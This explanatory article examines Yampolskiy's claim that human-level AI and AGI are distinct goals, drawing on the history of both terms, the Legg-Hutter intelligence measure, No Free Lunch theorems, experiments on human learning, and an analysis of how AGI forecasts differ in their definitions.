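# Yampolskiy's thesis that human-level AI and artificial general intelligence are different things

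## What "human-level AI" and "AGI" have meant

Most writers use "human-level AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) as synonyms for the long-term goal of artificial intelligence research, which is to build a machine that can handle a wide range of mental tasks. Older AI systems each handled only one, such as chess. Roman Yampolskiy (2020) argued in *Human ≠ AGI* that the two terms refer to different goals.

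Yampolskiy starts by imagining that a technology company announces it has built human-level AI and lets you try it. You ask the system to multiply 317 by 913 and to memorise your phone number, and it fails at both. The company sees no defect, because most people cannot do these things either, and many cannot work out 13 × 17 or recall what they had for breakfast last Tuesday. The system is therefore human-level, even though a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic.

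Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who directs the Cyber Security Lab at the University of Louisville, argues that humans are not general intelligences, because other agents can learn things that no human can. If so, a machine that only matched humans would fall short of AGI, and anyone who says "AGI" to mean "as capable as a person" is using the wrong term.

He posted the paper on the preprint server arXiv in July 2020. *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021), presented in August 2021 at the AI safety workshop of IJCAI, a large AI conference, repeats the argument almost word for word. Chapter 12 of Yampolskiy's *AI Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024) has the same title as the 2020 preprint.

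The thesis depends on what "general" means. For Yampolskiy, an agent (any person, animal or machine that acts and learns) is general if it can learn anything another agent can learn. This is a very demanding standard, because an agent fails it if there is even one skill that another agent can learn and it can't. He pictures an AGI as a superset of all possible narrow AIs, which are systems competent in one task or a small group of tasks. Its domain is every capability that anything could learn efficiently. Humans and other animals have what he calls limited domain generality, because they learn flexibly but only within certain domains. The multiplication example fits this definition only loosely, since the definition is about what an agent can learn. Most people fail at 317 × 913 in their heads, but a schoolchild with a pencil can learn to get 289,421.

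### How the two terms merged

The first known use of the term AGI is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper on future arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. Gubrud wanted a term for AI that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle. He defined it as systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can work in essentially any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. This definition uses humans as the standard, but Gubrud expected such machines to exceed it. They would not tire, they would have direct access to fast calculation and databases, and their owners could copy them without putting each copy through twenty years of schooling. He concluded that "merely to reproduce human intelligence is thus probably to surpass human capability".

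The term caught on through a separate suggestion by the AI researcher Shane Legg. Goertzel, in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, recalls that in "2002 or so" he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book provisionally titled "Real AI". He thought the title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates this to 2001 and adds that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The book defines AGI without mentioning humans, as a system with some self-understanding and autonomous self-control that can solve varied complex problems in varied contexts and learn to solve problems it did not know about when it was built.

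That is a much weaker requirement than learning everything learnable. Goertzel calls the word "general" problematic because "no real-world intelligence will ever be totally general", and he treats generality as a matter of degree. Goertzel, who did most to spread the term "AGI", would thus accept Yampolskiy's premise about humans and still use the term for systems with limits.

In 2005 Nils Nilsson, one of AI's early leaders, proposed a concrete test for "human-level AI". His "employment test" would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) quotes him as measuring progress by the fraction of ordinary human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Nilsson wanted one educable system that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do, rather than a collection of special-purpose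 programs.

Nilsson's "human" is the whole workforce, since no single person can do thousands of jobs. The human in Yampolskiy's product launch is a typical individual without pen or paper. A machine could reach one of these levels and be far from the other, so "human-level" means little unless the speaker specifies which humans and which tasks.

Publications then merged the two terms. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Adams, Arel and ten co-authors, including Goertzel, shortened "human-level artificial general intelligence" to "AGI" in the first sentence and adopted Nilsson's goal. *What is AGI?* (2013), an explainer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), presents the employment test as a test of "human-level AI" and adds that this is what its author has been calling AGI. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous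 systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". By July 2020, Wikipedia's entry, which Yampolskiy quotes, described AGI as the capacity to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues survey definitions of both terms as a single topic, and Google DeepMind's 2026 framework still compares systems with people.

So Yampolskiy is right that people use the terms interchangeably, and published usage supports him better than the two sources he cites, Wikipedia and a popular book. But that doesn't mean these people believe humans can learn everything. Most of them explicitly chose humans as a standard of comparison, and that choice can be unhelpful without being false. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from Marine Corps University, instead gives AGI as another name for superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds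 human abilities in all relevant domains.

### The Legg-Hutter measure

Saying that something is more general than a human requires a scale that does not have humans built into it. The best-known attempt is by Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed dozens of informal definitions into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

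$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the score of an agent $\pi$. Formally, $\pi$ is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action. An environment $\mu$ returns an observation and a reward after each action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, the player guesses how many heads come up when two coins are tossed, and a correct guess earns a reward. The best first guess is one head, but a good player who notices that the coins are biased changes the guess. The environment contains the goal, because it determines what earns a reward.

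$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is agent $\pi$'s expected total reward in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a fixed reference computer. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much.

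Unequal weighting is unavoidable because nobody can spread equal weight over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter give simpler environments more weight, following Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an intelligent person expects 10 after 2, 4, 6, 8. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but IQ tests would mark 58 wrong. Under this weighting, agents score higher on average when they prefer simple hypotheses.

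The formula gives specialists low scores. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, does very well in one fairly complex environment and badly in almost all others. A crude learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, and usually repeats the best one, gets a higher total. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run, gets the highest possible score by construction. Legg and Hutter were unsure how humans would score and had no experiments to settle it. People would do well in very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for the human senses, and they wondered whether people would score much higher than some machine learning algorithms.

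They also cannot be run exactly. No program can compute $K$ in general, so turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward, as Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. A real test has to sample a finite number of environments and approximate the weights. The weights also depend on the reference computer. Changing it shifts $K$ by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, though each bit doubles or halves a weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weighting.

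### The No Free Lunch theorem

Weighting all problems equally gives a very different result. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, showed that an algorithm that does better on one class of problems does correspondingly worse on another. Their earlier report, *No Free Lunch Theorems for Search*, states that all algorithms that look for the highest or lowest value of a function perform exactly the same when averaged over all possible functions. A related theorem about learning from data shows that, averaged over every possible problem, a method that picks the hypothesis with the best record on past data predicts new cases no better than one that picks the worst.

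A toy case with two boxes, each either empty or holding a prize, shows why. There are four possible arrangements: prizes in neither box, only the left, only the right, or both. A searcher who opens the left box first finds a prize immediately in two of the four, and so does a searcher who opens the right box first. If all four arrangements count equally, neither strategy is better.

Now suppose there is never a prize in the right box only, which leaves three arrangements. Left-first succeeds at once in two of them and right-first in one, so they no longer tie. Igel and Toussaint (2004) state the exact condition in *A No-Free-Lunch Theorem for Non-Uniform Distributions of Target Functions*: with equal weights over a finite set of functions, all algorithms tie if and only if the set is closed under permutation. Here, that means swapping the contents of the boxes must always give an arrangement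 in the set. The original set of four meets this condition, but the set of three doesn't, because swapping "left only" gives "right only", which has been excluded.

The result therefore depends entirely on the assumption that every problem counts equally. Almost all possible problems have no pattern, so past experience is no guide to the next case. Legg and Hutter give more weight to problems with short descriptions, which have patterns to find, so systems that learn do better than systems that guess. A claim about performance "across all possible problems" has no definite meaning without a set of weights.

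### Chollet's ladder

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) makes the same point about the real world. Its laws of physics make it a specialised environment, and the tasks that arise in it are not an even sample of all conceivable problems. He grades systems on ordered levels by how well they handle situations that differ from those they have already met, particularly situations that their developers had not met either.

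1. No generalization. Nothing is new to the system, as with a program that plays tic-tac-toe by running through every possibility.
2. Local generalization, or robustness. The system handles new examples of a known task. An image classifier trained on many labelled photographs can tell cats from dogs in photographs it has not seen.
3. Broad generalization, or flexibility. The system handles a whole category of related tasks, including situations its makers could not foresee. A robot that walks into an unfamiliar kitchen and makes coffee would qualify.
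4. Extreme generalization. The system handles entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones. Humans are here. Where the tasks are those that fall within human experience, Chollet calls this rung "generality".
5. Universality. The system handles any task that anything could practically tackle in our universe.

Chollet adds the fifth rung only as a theoretical possibility, and he distinguishes it from the wider "every possible problem" of the No Free Lunch theorem. Yampolskiy's AGI also belongs on the fifth rung, since he limits it to what an agent can learn efficiently. The theorem alone does not show that this rung is unattainable.

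Yampolskiy quotes Chollet at length as an ally, and the two agree about where humans stand, but they disagree about which rung to call "general". Chollet thinks it "conceptually unsound" to aim at universal intelligence, because a measure of intelligence needs a definite range of tasks, and human tasks are the only range that researchers can now assess. He therefore keeps the word on the fourth rung, with a warning that it means general "in a limited sense". Yampolskiy moves it to the fifth rung and also holds that an AGI there equals superintelligence in capability, a claim that is not part of either definition.

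| Term | Meaning | Must it learn things no human can? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human-level AI | AI that matches humans in the tasks humans can do. The speaker has to say which humans and which tasks. | No |
| AGI in the common sense | AI that matches people on most or all cognitive tasks, which makes it a kind of human-level AI | No |
| AGI in Yampolskiy's sense | An agent that can learn anything any other agent can learn | Yes, if such things exist |
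| Superintelligence | AI far above humans in nearly all domains | Not by definition: it could do human tasks far faster or better |

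## Testing the claim that humans are not general intelligences

Yampolskiy's argument has three steps:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything another agent can learn.
2. At least one task that some agent can learn is beyond every human.
3. So humans are not general.

The argument depends on its second step, since the first is a definition and the third follows from the other two. Yampolskiy sorts tasks into "easy" ones such as walking, "hard" ones such as playing Go or the violin, and "impossible" ones, which no human could learn efficiently. He adds that people without computers can't do the impossible ones "to any degree" and are unlikely ever to learn them.

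### Tasks that nobody had learned

His examples are tasks that narrow AI could already do in 2020. Programs could estimate what a speaker looks like from their voice, recover passwords from the sound of typing, and tell a person's sex, age and smoking status from a photograph of the retina. He also lists using lightbulbs as microphones and sending messages by heat.

Some of these tasks are poor tests of learning. Using a lightbulb as a microphone requires detecting vibrations too small to see, which a computer can't do either without a sensor. Most listeners can guess a stranger's sex and rough age over the phone, which narrows down the face, so estimating a face from a voice is not beyond people "to any degree".

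Retinal photographs are a better test, because the person and the program get the same picture. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023) tested whether people could learn to tell male retinas from female ones, which ophthalmologists are not trained to do. They trained a neural network on the task and produced images showing which parts of a photograph most affected its answers. They used these images to form 14 hypotheses about how male and female retinas differ. Nine held up in 100 new photographs, and five of those held up again in another 400. For example, male eyes had longer and more branched blood vessels and a darker ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

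Twenty-six ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal images took a 100-question test. Each question showed a male and a female retina side by side and asked which was male. The ophthalmologists got 51.6% right and the novices 52.0%, no better than guessing. Both groups then trained for about 15 minutes, with a short presentation on the differences and 50 practice pairs with feedback. When they repeated the test, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the novices 66.2%.

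None of the participants could do this task at first, but they learned to do it moderately well in 15 minutes. A network had to find the differences first, but nobody used one during the test, and being taught is an ordinary way to learn. Finding a feature can be much harder than learning to use it. Delavari and colleagues compare the result to an earlier experiment on telling the sex of day-old chicks, in which novices matched professionals with years of experience once someone had explained what to look for.

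People can sometimes learn a task without having it explained. In *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers* (Hegdé, 2020), untrained people learned to detect signs of certain cancers from only mammograms and feedback on their answers. Radiologists could already do this, so the task was not among those listed as "impossible" for humans.

Another of the paper's examples has the same weakness. Yampolskiy quotes Chollet, who notes that people asked to find the longest route through a set of points do worse than the very simple rule of always going next to the farthest unvisited point. Anyone can learn that rule in a minute.

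Networks are still far ahead of people at telling sex from retinas. A network's score is the chance that it rates a random male retina as more likely to be male than a random female one, so it can be compared with the human results on pairs. Delavari and colleagues' network, trained on about 3,300 photographs, scored 0.66 on one set and 0.73 on another. An earlier network trained on 1.8 million scored 0.97. In the Centre for Brain Health's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference*, Ipek Oruc, who led the human study, takes people's remaining errors as a sign that there are more differences to discover. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) describes the features behind the best network's score as still elusive, so nobody knows whether people could get from 66% to 97%. For smoking, the same network scored only 0.71.

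Yampolskiy's definition doesn't specify how well an agent must do a task to count as having learned it. If a moderate score is enough, the retinal example fails. If the agent must match the best other agent, the second step is easy to support with chess. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) points out that Magnus Carlsen, whom many regard as the greatest player ever, is good at chess only by human standards. Programs that are not especially hard to write play far better. On this reading the second step is almost certainly true, but most people who have played a chess program already believe it.

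### The scrambled optic nerve

Yampolskiy's most detailed example comes from Yann LeCun, an AI researcher and Turing Award winner, who gave it in the 2019 AI Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cuts the nerve and inserts a device that connects the fibres to the brain in a fixed random order. No information is lost, because every signal still reaches the brain, though in the wrong place. LeCun is sure that the person would never learn to see as well as other people, even if the operation took place in infancy. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mostly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in the world usually belong to the same object. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would reach neurons that aren't connected to each other.

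LeCun calls this thought experiment only "quasi-mathematical", but it is a good reason to think that human vision depends on a particular kind of input. Yampolskiy's second step also requires some other agent to cope with the scrambled signal better than the person does. That seems likely, because neighbouring fibres tend to be active together, so a program with long enough recordings could work out which fibres were neighbours and put them back in order. A person with the recordings and a computer could do this too, though not by sight alone.

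Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) ran a milder version of the experiment in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*. They had people play a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids enemies and takes a key to a door, without telling them the goal. They then redrew the game to hide different kinds of familiar cue, but kept its layout and solution the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

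| What the redrawn game hid or changed | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| What each object is (all became plain blocks) | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Which surfaces are platforms or ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| What each object is, with misleading pictures (enemies became coins) | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| Which platforms and ladders are alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Where the objects are (decoy blocks everywhere) | 7.7 | 20.2 |
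| All the visual cues together | 20 | 40 |

In the last version, players wandered almost at random, and many told the researchers they could solve it only by memorising it. So many gave up that Dubey and colleagues raised the pay from $1 to $2.25.

People clearly bring a lot of knowledge to a new game and do worse without it, but they can still learn. In a separate, simpler game, hiding the cues raised the number of key presses people needed from about 3,000 to 6,500. A learning program that started with no knowledge of the world needed about 4 million either way. Yampolskiy's argument would lead one to expect that the change wouldn't affect the program, but even with the cues hidden, the program needed about 600 times as many key presses as people did. The redrawn games also kept neighbouring points together and left gravity and the arrow keys as normal, so they can't show what would happen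 with LeCun's device.

### The 120-year test

To prove that a task is beyond people, Yampolskiy proposes estimating how fast an average person can work through the material, then showing that the person could not finish in 120 years, a very generous lifespan. A computer could finish the same task in seconds.

A 120-year life lasts about 3.8 billion seconds. If a task takes a trillion examples to learn, a person who got through one every second without sleeping would need about 31,700 years, or 264 such lifetimes. At ten examples a second, it would still take 26 lifetimes.

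The text used to train a large language model runs to about 10 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checks some of LeCun's figures, estimates that reading that much would take about 95,000 years without a break. By the 120-year test, nobody could learn to write English. Yet a fluent ten-year-old has lived only about 315 million seconds and can't have heard a trillion words. The number of examples needed depends on the learner as well as the task, so the test works only if no method of learning could need fewer than the test assumes.

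Some tasks do meet that condition. One is memorising the results of a trillion coin tosses. The list has no pattern, so a person would have to go through every result. At ten tosses a second, that would take 26 lifetimes, even if the person forgot nothing. The same list takes up 125 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop. Yampolskiy includes memorising a phone number among the basic abilities he would test in an AI, so he should count this task too. It supports his second step better than any of the examples in his paper, though hardly anyone would associate it with intelligence.

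### Whether tools count

Yampolskiy limits his claim to "computer-unaided humans", which rules out a person putting the list on the laptop. He needs this limit because a person with a computer can do whatever the computer can.

The limit is reasonable because without it, people would get credit for what their machines had learned. But it is hard to say what counts as a tool. Writing is one, and the schoolchild who multiplied 317 by 913 needed a pencil. AI systems also use databases and calculators, so a fair comparison would allow tools to both sides or to neither. Yampolskiy's rule makes sense for asking what a brain can hold, but much less for asking what people can get done, since they rarely work alone or without tools. He accepts that humanity as a whole might outperform a machine that beats every individual person.

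### Hassabis's objection

In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that people only seem general to themselves. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this was "just plain incorrect". According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence “complete BS”*, Hassabis thinks LeCun confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepts, citing the No Free Lunch theorem, that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he argues that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and he regards brains and large AI models as "approximate Turing Machines". A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation.

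LeCun and Hassabis also disagreed about chess. LeCun said people are bad at it because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis found it amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all, along with science and the 747.

Hassabis's claim about Turing machines relies heavily on the endless tape. A brain has limited memory, so a person can match a Turing machine only by using a tool, such as an unlimited supply of paper. Running any program is also easier than working out the right program from examples, which no computable learner can do for every computable task.

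LeCun called the disagreement largely semantic, according to Benzinga's *Elon Musk Backs Demis Hassabis In Dispute With Meta's Yann LeCun*. He granted that the brain is equivalent to a Turing machine in theory, but said it is extremely inefficient at most problems and can represent only a tiny fraction of possible functions. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, repeated this argument in February 2026. They also consider the usual case for human generality circular, because people define generality by what humans can do and then conclude that humans are general.

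LeCun's point about functions comes from a count in the 2019 interview. Treat each fibre in the optic nerve as either on or off, and suppose the brain has to learn to answer yes or no to each possible pattern. With two fibres there are 4 patterns. Each can get a yes or a no, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible functions. With three fibres there are 8 patterns and 256 functions. A million fibres give $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ patterns and therefore

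$$2^{2^{1{,}000{,}000}}$$

functions. The brain can compute only a minute share of these, and LeCun concludes that people are "ridiculously specialized".

However, the same count applies to any machine. A machine with $M$ bits of memory, including its program, has at most $2^M$ possible states. It needs a different state for each function it might have learned, so it can learn at most $2^M$ of them. To be able to learn every function in LeCun's example, it would need $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ bits, a number with 301,030 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81 digits. Even for black-and-white pictures 17 pixels square, a machine that could learn every yes-or-no function would need about $10^{87}$ bits, or ten million for every atom. Brains and data centres both fall far short of this, so the count can't show that one is more general than the other.

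It doesn't directly refute Yampolskiy's idea of AGI either, since he requires an AGI to learn only what some other agent can learn, and no physical agent can learn most of these functions. The coin tosses are a bigger problem for him. A laptop that can hold a trillion results beats every human, but a machine with twice the memory beats the laptop, and so on for as long as anyone can build a bigger machine. By Yampolskiy's definition, none of these machines is general except perhaps the largest that could ever exist. He could reply that an AGI would acquire more memory, but then it is hard to see why a human shouldn't be allowed a notebook.

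Goldfeder and colleagues accept something close to this result. They think no system with finite resources could be truly general, and they want researchers to stop aiming for AGI. They therefore agree with Yampolskiy that humans are not general, but disagree that AGI is a further target a machine could reach.

### General at which tasks, and with what resources

Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that calling an agent "general" has no definite meaning until the speaker specifies a set of tasks, the weight of each task, what counts as success, and a budget of computing power, memory, examples, time and tool use.

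Majumdar's first theorem is that the same agent can be general under one set of weights and not under another. Majumdar proves this by taking an agent that does better on one task than on another, putting all the weight on the task it does better, and then moving it all to the other. The proof is incomplete because Majumdar's definition of AGI also requires, for example, that earlier practice improves the agent's performance, which a good score on a single task doesn't guarantee. The conclusion still holds for any agent that qualifies as general under some weighting and has tasks it can't do, since moving enough weight onto those tasks will disqualify it.

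A small shift in the task weights can make an agent fail the definition. If the definition lets an agent fail on 5% of tasks by weight, moving 6% of the weight onto a task it always fails is enough. Majumdar describes such shifts as arbitrarily small, but the theorem covers only shifts larger than the permitted failure rate.

Majumdar avoids definitions that require success on every task in a set, because adding one awkward task can disqualify an agent that hasn't changed. Yampolskiy's definition has this requirement, so an agent that has mastered all of medicine can still fail to qualify because of one task involving a list of coin tosses.

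Majumdar's scheme also clarifies how Yampolskiy and Hassabis differ. Yampolskiy considers every task that any agent could learn and allows people only one lifetime and no computer. On those terms, he is right that humans are not general. Hassabis sets no limit on time or memory, so a person with enough paper could carry out any computation, though they could not learn every computation from examples.

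## Finding out what an AGI forecast predicts

A prediction that AGI will arrive by 2030 could refer to very different machines. One forecaster may mean a program that does office work as well as an average employee, and another a program that outdoes every living scientist. Five questions, asked in this order, show which machine a forecast is about:

1. Which humans does the forecaster compare the AI with? It could be a typical adult, an expert in each field, or all of humanity working together.
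2. Which tasks count? Some forecasters count only mental tests, some only paid work at a desk, and some all work, including surgery and wiring a house.
3. Must the AI match people at most of these tasks or at every one? One stubborn task can delay "every" by decades.
4. Must it already do the tasks, or is it enough that it could learn them?
5. Do any of the tasks lie beyond what humans can learn? AGI in Yampolskiy's sense includes such tasks if any exist, and human-level AI doesn't.

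### Definitions in current use

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten broad mental abilities, each worth 10% of the total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built from a century of data on ability tests. A system has to pass every test to reach 100%, which counts as AGI. The tests include arithmetic, reading, reaction time and recalling the plot of a film, but exclude physical skills and specialised job knowledge. Most check what a system can already do, though some check whether it can learn and retain something new. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%. Hendrycks and colleagues state that their definition is about "human-level AI, not economy-level AI".

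The Google DeepMind framework by Burnell and colleagues also has ten abilities, but no single pass mark. They propose giving the same tasks, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults who finished secondary school. Each system then gets a profile showing what percentage of people it beats on each ability. The profiles they describe include one above the median on all ten abilities and one at the 99th percentile on all ten.

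Even the first of these is harder to meet than it sounds. If the ten abilities were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, so the real share is higher, but it must still be well under half. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten would probably have a better overall profile than any individual, even though some people could match it on any one ability.

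*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), another Google DeepMind paper, uses "AGI" for a system at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. It compares the system with individuals today because better technology makes people more capable. If the comparison included people with future technology, they could in theory match a superintelligence at anything by building one and giving it the task.

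All three definitions describe human-level AI, because a system could meet any of them without being able to learn anything that no human can learn. Yampolskiy writes that an AGI restricted to the domains and capacity of human expertise "is the same as HLAI", his abbreviation for human-level AI. Goldfeder and colleagues consider the Hendrycks definition "unnecessarily narrow", and also inconsistent because it calls human cognition general. These objections concern the name and the goal, so they give no reason to doubt a forecast of when a machine will pass the tests.

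An AGI in Yampolskiy's sense could learn every human task, so it can't arrive before human-level AI does. A forecast for human-level AI therefore gives an earliest date for such an AGI, but it doesn't show how much later that AGI might come or whether it is possible at all.

### What surveys asked

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of AI researchers. In it, 1,714 respondents estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their combined answers gave a 50% chance by 2047. Asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply, 774 respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116.

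These dates ought to be close together, since occupations are made up of tasks. The five questions above don't separate the two targets either. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers were 69 years apart, but suggest several possible reasons. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents had to give dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some may also have been predicting when employers would use the machines, although both questions told them to "think feasibility, not adoption".

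The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. They asked others for the chance within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that can do every task, the 50% point was 17 years away with the first form and 34 with the second. The headline date of 2047 combines answers to both forms.

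Readers easily miss these details. One example is the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), which language models mostly drafted and researchers checked. It states that the 2116 target requires economic deployment as well as capability, but the survey's wording rules that out. The report also uses "high-level machine intelligence" for two different targets. In the summary it means machines that outperform humans at every task, as in the 2023 survey, but in the chapter on definitions it means machines that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is much easier.

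The 2023 answers are now mainly of historical interest. Respondents expected AI to take 22 years to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. Genewein and colleagues note that by 2026 OpenAI had used AI to prove that solutions to a forced version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can blow up in finite time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a newer survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The survey defines AGI as a commercially available system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour. No single person comes close to this standard, since nobody excels at law, accounting, programming and every other such occupation,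 though some people in each occupation do perform at that level.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events, gave the same probability and a median of 2047. "AGI by 2050" is therefore a misleading summary of the experts' view. Half of 80% is 40%, so their answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. They also gave a 75% chance by 2065 if it happens at all, or 60% overall, which puts the even-odds date somewhere between 2050 and 2065. (This is approximate, because it combines medians from separate questions.)

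The headline dates, 2047 from the 2023 survey and 2050 from the 2026 one, are for different questions, so comparing them alone can mislead about how much opinion changed. The 2023 question covered every task, while the 2026 question leaves out physical work and allows failure on a tenth of the rest. The newer panel gave a later date for what looks in most respects like an easier target, but this may be because the panel also includes economists and policy researchers. Its members had to predict whether more than half of them would agree that AGI exists. In a footnote, the Forecasting Research Institute words the target differently, as beating "top human performance" instead of the 90th percentile.

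### Dates from individual forecasters

Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI in two to three years, around 2028 or 2029. Earlier in the year he had said three to five years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. In an earlier interview, covered in heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he had said five to ten. In that interview he defined AGI as a system with all ("And I mean all") the cognitive abilities that humans have.

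For Hassabis, "all" includes the abilities of exceptional people. He has proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The median human and nearly every physicist would fail, but the ability being tested is within the human range because Einstein had it. A system could therefore meet the AGI standard of Genewein and colleagues, who work for Hassabis's company, and still fall far short of his.

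Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, also predicted two to three years, in January 2025. Kanchwala quotes his target as AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks", and warns that the definitions differ. An AI could meet Amodei's target while still failing at some tasks, which Hassabis's "all" does not allow. It could also beat almost all humans at physics without beating Einstein.

| Forecast | Compared with | Tasks | Most or every? | Date |
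| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 survey, tasks | Human workers | All work | Every task | 50% by 2047 |
| 2023 survey, occupations | Human workers | All work | Every occupation | 50% by 2116 |
| 2026 panel, experts | 90th-percentile professionals | Non-physical work | 90% of tasks in every such occupation | 80% by 2100; median of 2050 if it happens |
| Amodei, January 2025 | Almost all humans | Not limited | Almost all | 2027 to early 2028 |
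| Hassabis, October 2026 | Humans, including the most gifted | Cognitive abilities | Every one | About 2028 or 2029 |

These forecasts all give dates for human-level AI, though they use different thresholds for it. None of them requires a machine to learn something that no human could learn.

Forecasters can also be decades apart for reasons that have little to do with definitions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a median date of around 2031 for AGI from Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, while Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, has argued for timelines of several decades. Sarma and colleagues report that Lifland's co-author Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues use a demanding target, AI that matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks. Anyone comparing "2031" with "several decades" should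 first check that both dates are for that target. Even if they are, some of the gap would probably remain. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Forecasting sites deal with this by fixing the conditions in advance, so that everyone forecasts the same thing, even if the definition is a poor one. Metaculus, which combines forecasts from its users, has four conditions for its AGI question. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises them, and reports that in February 2026 the site's forecasters gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033.

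### Why matching people at everything means beating them at most things

AI abilities improve at different rates. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. For a system like this to match an educated adult at everything, its memory would have to catch up, and its mathematics would probably keep improving in the meantime. AI will match people at every task only when the last of its abilities reaches the human level, and by then most of the others will have been above that level for some time.

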